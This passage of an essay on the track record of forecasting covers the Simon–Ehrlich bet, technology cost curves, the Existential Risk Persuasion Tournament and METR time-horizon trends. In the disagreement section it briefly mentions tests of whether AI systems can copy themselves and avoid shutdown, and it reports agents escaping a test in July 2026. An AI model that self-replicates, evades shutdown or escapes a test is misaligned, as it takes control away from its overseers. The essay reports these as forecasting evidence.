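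Luck clearly played a part. For instance, a cartel of tin producers propped up the price of tin until the cartel ran out of money in 1985. But the reruns are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look, because many of them overlap. A bet from 1900 to 1910 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1901 to 1911, and the data contain only about ten decades that don't overlap. Ehrlich could easily have won six of those ten even if each bet were a coin toss. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier check by McClintick and Emmett, who found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades, as well as a single bet spanning the whole century.

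The terms also favoured Ehrlich whenever prices were volatile. If one metal doubled in price and another halved, $200 of the first would become $400 and $200 of the second would become $100, so a buyer of both would gain $100 even though the two prices had changed by the same factor. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, which is a bet against an asset's price. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, but Simon's possible losses had no limit.

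The bet was also a poor test of Simon's theory. Simon cared about what people could afford, but the bet adjusted prices for inflation and not for wages. A worker whose pay rises by 20 per cent in a decade can afford more copper even if copper costs 10 per cent more.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a set of new bets, including that the world would get warmer and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide. Both predictions came true. Simon refused all the bets because, according to *Truth Serum*, he thought they weren't really about human wellbeing. He compared them to the Olympics, where he was willing to bet that athletes' performances would improve. His objection is reasonable, since warming does not itself measure how well people live, but it applies equally to the price of tungsten, which was part of his earlier bet with Ehrlich.

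### Forecasts of technology costs

Price forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of human welfare, because people who disagree can look up the actual price. Researchers have used price records to test trend extrapolation on many technologies at once.

In a 2013 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to the data available up to an earlier year and comparing its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, forecast best. A generalised version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two formulas usually gave similar forecasts because production tended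 to grow at a steady rate.

Farmer and François Lafond went further in 2016, using 53 technologies to work out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random change of typical size *K*. A forecaster who has *m* years of past changes and looks *τ* years ahead should expect an error with variance

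*K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future random changes. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the average rate, an error whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and in longer forecasts the misjudged rate matters more.

If a product costs £100 and its price has fallen by about 5 per cent a year for 20 years, with typical random changes of 10 per cent, the formula gives these forecasts.

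| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £78 | £61 to £100 |
| 20 | £37 | £20 to £69 |
| 50 | £8 | £2 to £31 |

The errors were larger than the simplest model predicted, because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model described the size of the errors well. This is useful because forecasters can plan for errors when they know how large they are likely to be.

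The formula applies to technologies that people thought worth tracking for years, which probably leaves out many that stagnated and disappeared. It also assumes that the underlying rate of progress never changes, so it does not allow for structural breaks. Even a good forecast of the cost of a solar panel or a transistor does not predict how people will use it.

### Sudden jumps

In a 2020 study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace and her colleagues examined 37 technological trends for moments when progress jumped far ahead of its previous rate. They measured each jump in years of progress at that previous rate, so a sudden gain of 50 units in a record that had been improving by one unit a year counted as about 50 years.

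They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure. The atomic bomb was the most dramatic. The energy released by a given weight of explosive had risen so slowly for a thousand years that the bomb equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. But it was not clearly a jump in destructive power per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. Whether a technology breaks a trend can therefore depend on what the forecaster measures.

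The study found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this is not a base rate for technology in general. The study does show that such jumps happen, and that smooth progress so far doesn't rule one out. The trend in explosives would have been an excellent guide for centuries, but it would not have predicted the power of nuclear weapons, the most important technology in that trend.

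### Reviews of long-range predictions

Broader predictions are much harder to score. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from them. Most were too vague to judge, and forecasters seldom gave probabilities. He also found few comparisons with a simple baseline, such as assuming nothing will change. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell a skilled forecaster from someone who answered easy questions.

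Holden Karnofsky was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and to score each on whether it had come true and how difficult it had been to make. The three writers had many successes and many failures, and Karnofsky argued that this was no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting.

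A few months later the programmer Dan Luu assessed different forecasters by a stricter standard and reached a harsher verdict. He counted a prediction as correct only if it was specific and came true by its date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had claimed 86 per cent accuracy for one set of his own predictions, scored about 7 per cent. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won every bet. Luu thought the successful forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors, while the unsuccessful ones applied one big idea to everything. He noted that the futurist Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important and likely to continue just before it stopped.

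A percentage of correct predictions can mislead because it depends on how easy the predictions were. Anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting that the sun will rise. Caplan often bets against dramatic change, and such bets usually win, but someone who makes them can still be badly wrong once. None of these reviews scored whether people's lives had become better overall. That would have required deciding in advance how to weigh a longer life against, say, a war or the loss of a trade, and hardly any forecaster has done so.

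### Early forecasts about AI

AI has a reputation for failed predictions, and Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found it partly deserved. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

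But some of the most famous examples are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious. About 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that.

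People who quote only the wildest forecasts are using evidence selectively, as are people who list only silly panics. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s were often too optimistic, but Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Someone who concluded from this history that AI always disappoints would have been poorly prepared for the 2020s.

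### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of expert opinion on such questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win money for persuading each other.

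Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe means the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years.

| By 2100, because of AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. They may have been better forecasters, but superforecasters scored well mostly by predicting each other, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

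The experts were not a neutral sample either. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that about 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Another reader points to a separate survey of the public, in which people asked for the odds of extinction gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the difference had surprised the researchers, though he expected it to be smaller among tournament participants. If wording affects experts even a small fraction as much, the gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent could partly reflect how people express very small probabilities.

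Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, because nobody could soon prove them wrong on distant questions. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

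### Why the two sides disagreed

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and published the results in 2024. The institute reported that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

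The sceptics and the worried group both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The two groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group.

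Much of the gap came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, as an example of encounters between unequal powers. This is reference class tennis again, even though the participants had weeks to settle the dispute and good reason to try.

The participants also looked for questions, most of them with answers due by 2030, that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 is related evidence, but it does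 not answer the question about copying and shutdown.

### The first scores

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests. Three are standard sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

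| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all of them. If they count as one surprise, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which is the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a ratio of about 65.

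The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how many machines would be built to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts overestimated by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and were more accurate only in the field where it happened. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

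Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. This is the best recent evidence in favour of extending trends. The institute adds that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Nearly any forecast of continuity will do well on such questions over two or three years.

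### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, gives forecasts of when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

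Among experts, 57.5 per cent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public. This is a broad judgement of welfare, which the panellists had no agreed way to measure. A majority of experts also expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, so they must have thought other gains would outweigh this loss.

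In the next month's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, if AI progressed slowly up to 2030. If it progressed rapidly, the figure was 10 per cent. Experts put the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, at 62 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 70 per cent.

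The panels and questions behind the tournament's 12 per cent in 2022 and the 2026 answers differ, so comparing them does not show that experts have become less worried. The 2026 answers do show that the same group can expect AI to be good on balance and still see a serious chance of catastrophe, as we would expect if these are separate claims.

### Extending the trend in AI capability

People who forecast human welfare by extrapolating trends must also decide how to treat the trend in AI itself. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By METR's figures, this was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude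 Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. In two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 210 hours at the 196-day pace and about 4,700 hours at the 89-day pace.

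| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In full-time work by one person |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | About 210 hours | Five weeks |
| 4 months | About 1,020 hours | Six months |
| 89 days | About 4,700 hours | More than two years |

The measurements have become less reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and it says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, a 20 per cent error shifts the forecast by less than six weeks. The 16-hour limit is more serious, because forecasters could miss a slowdown or a jump beyond it. The tasks are also mostly in software, and the horizons are measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for many jobs.

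METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. When the institute's April survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

Extending the trend therefore gives a reassuring forecast for life expectancy and a disruptive one for AI. Both trends could continue for a while, since more capable AI may well help cure diseases. But all the improvement in living conditions so far took place while machines could do only a small part of human mental work. If AI capability keeps improving, that will no longer be true, and there could be a structural break in the trend in living conditions. Engines displaced horses in this way after years of improvement. A forecaster who extends one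 trend and ignores the other needs a reason, such as the slow spread of new technology, and her forecast then depends on that reason as well as on the historical record.

### From short-term scores to long-term judgement

In the tournament, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on three-year forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest, so short-term accuracy did not help show which forecasts for 2100 to trust. The weak correlation may be partly because there were only 38 questions and most participants scored about equally well, leaving little variation in accuracy to compare with their risk estimates. More outcomes will be known in 2030.

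Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show which group forecast better, because nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent, so it is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast as on the experts'.

Short-term scores are more useful for testing the steps in a long-term forecast. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. By her own reasoning, a superforecaster who has underestimated AI progress and now thinks an early arrival more likely should raise her estimate of the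 risk. But even if she became certain of that arrival, her estimate would rise only to 1 per cent, far below the worried group's 20 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, and test scores in mathematics don't bear on that.

Long-term forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey of AI researchers that produced the 2047 date for machines outperforming people at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Employers need time to adopt new machines, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain that way.

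AI systems may soon make it cheaper to study these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* discusses a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that by July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably caught up on the institute's own set of questions, meaning that the difference was too small to detect. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals did better than the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

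These contests mostly concern events a few months away. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that nobody yet knows how far the systems' success extends to less conventional questions, including what would happen if a government chose one policy over another. An AI system that forecasts elections well has shown skill at predicting a kind of event with many past cases. To estimate the chance of extinction, it would have the same shortage of past cases to work from as a superforecaster.
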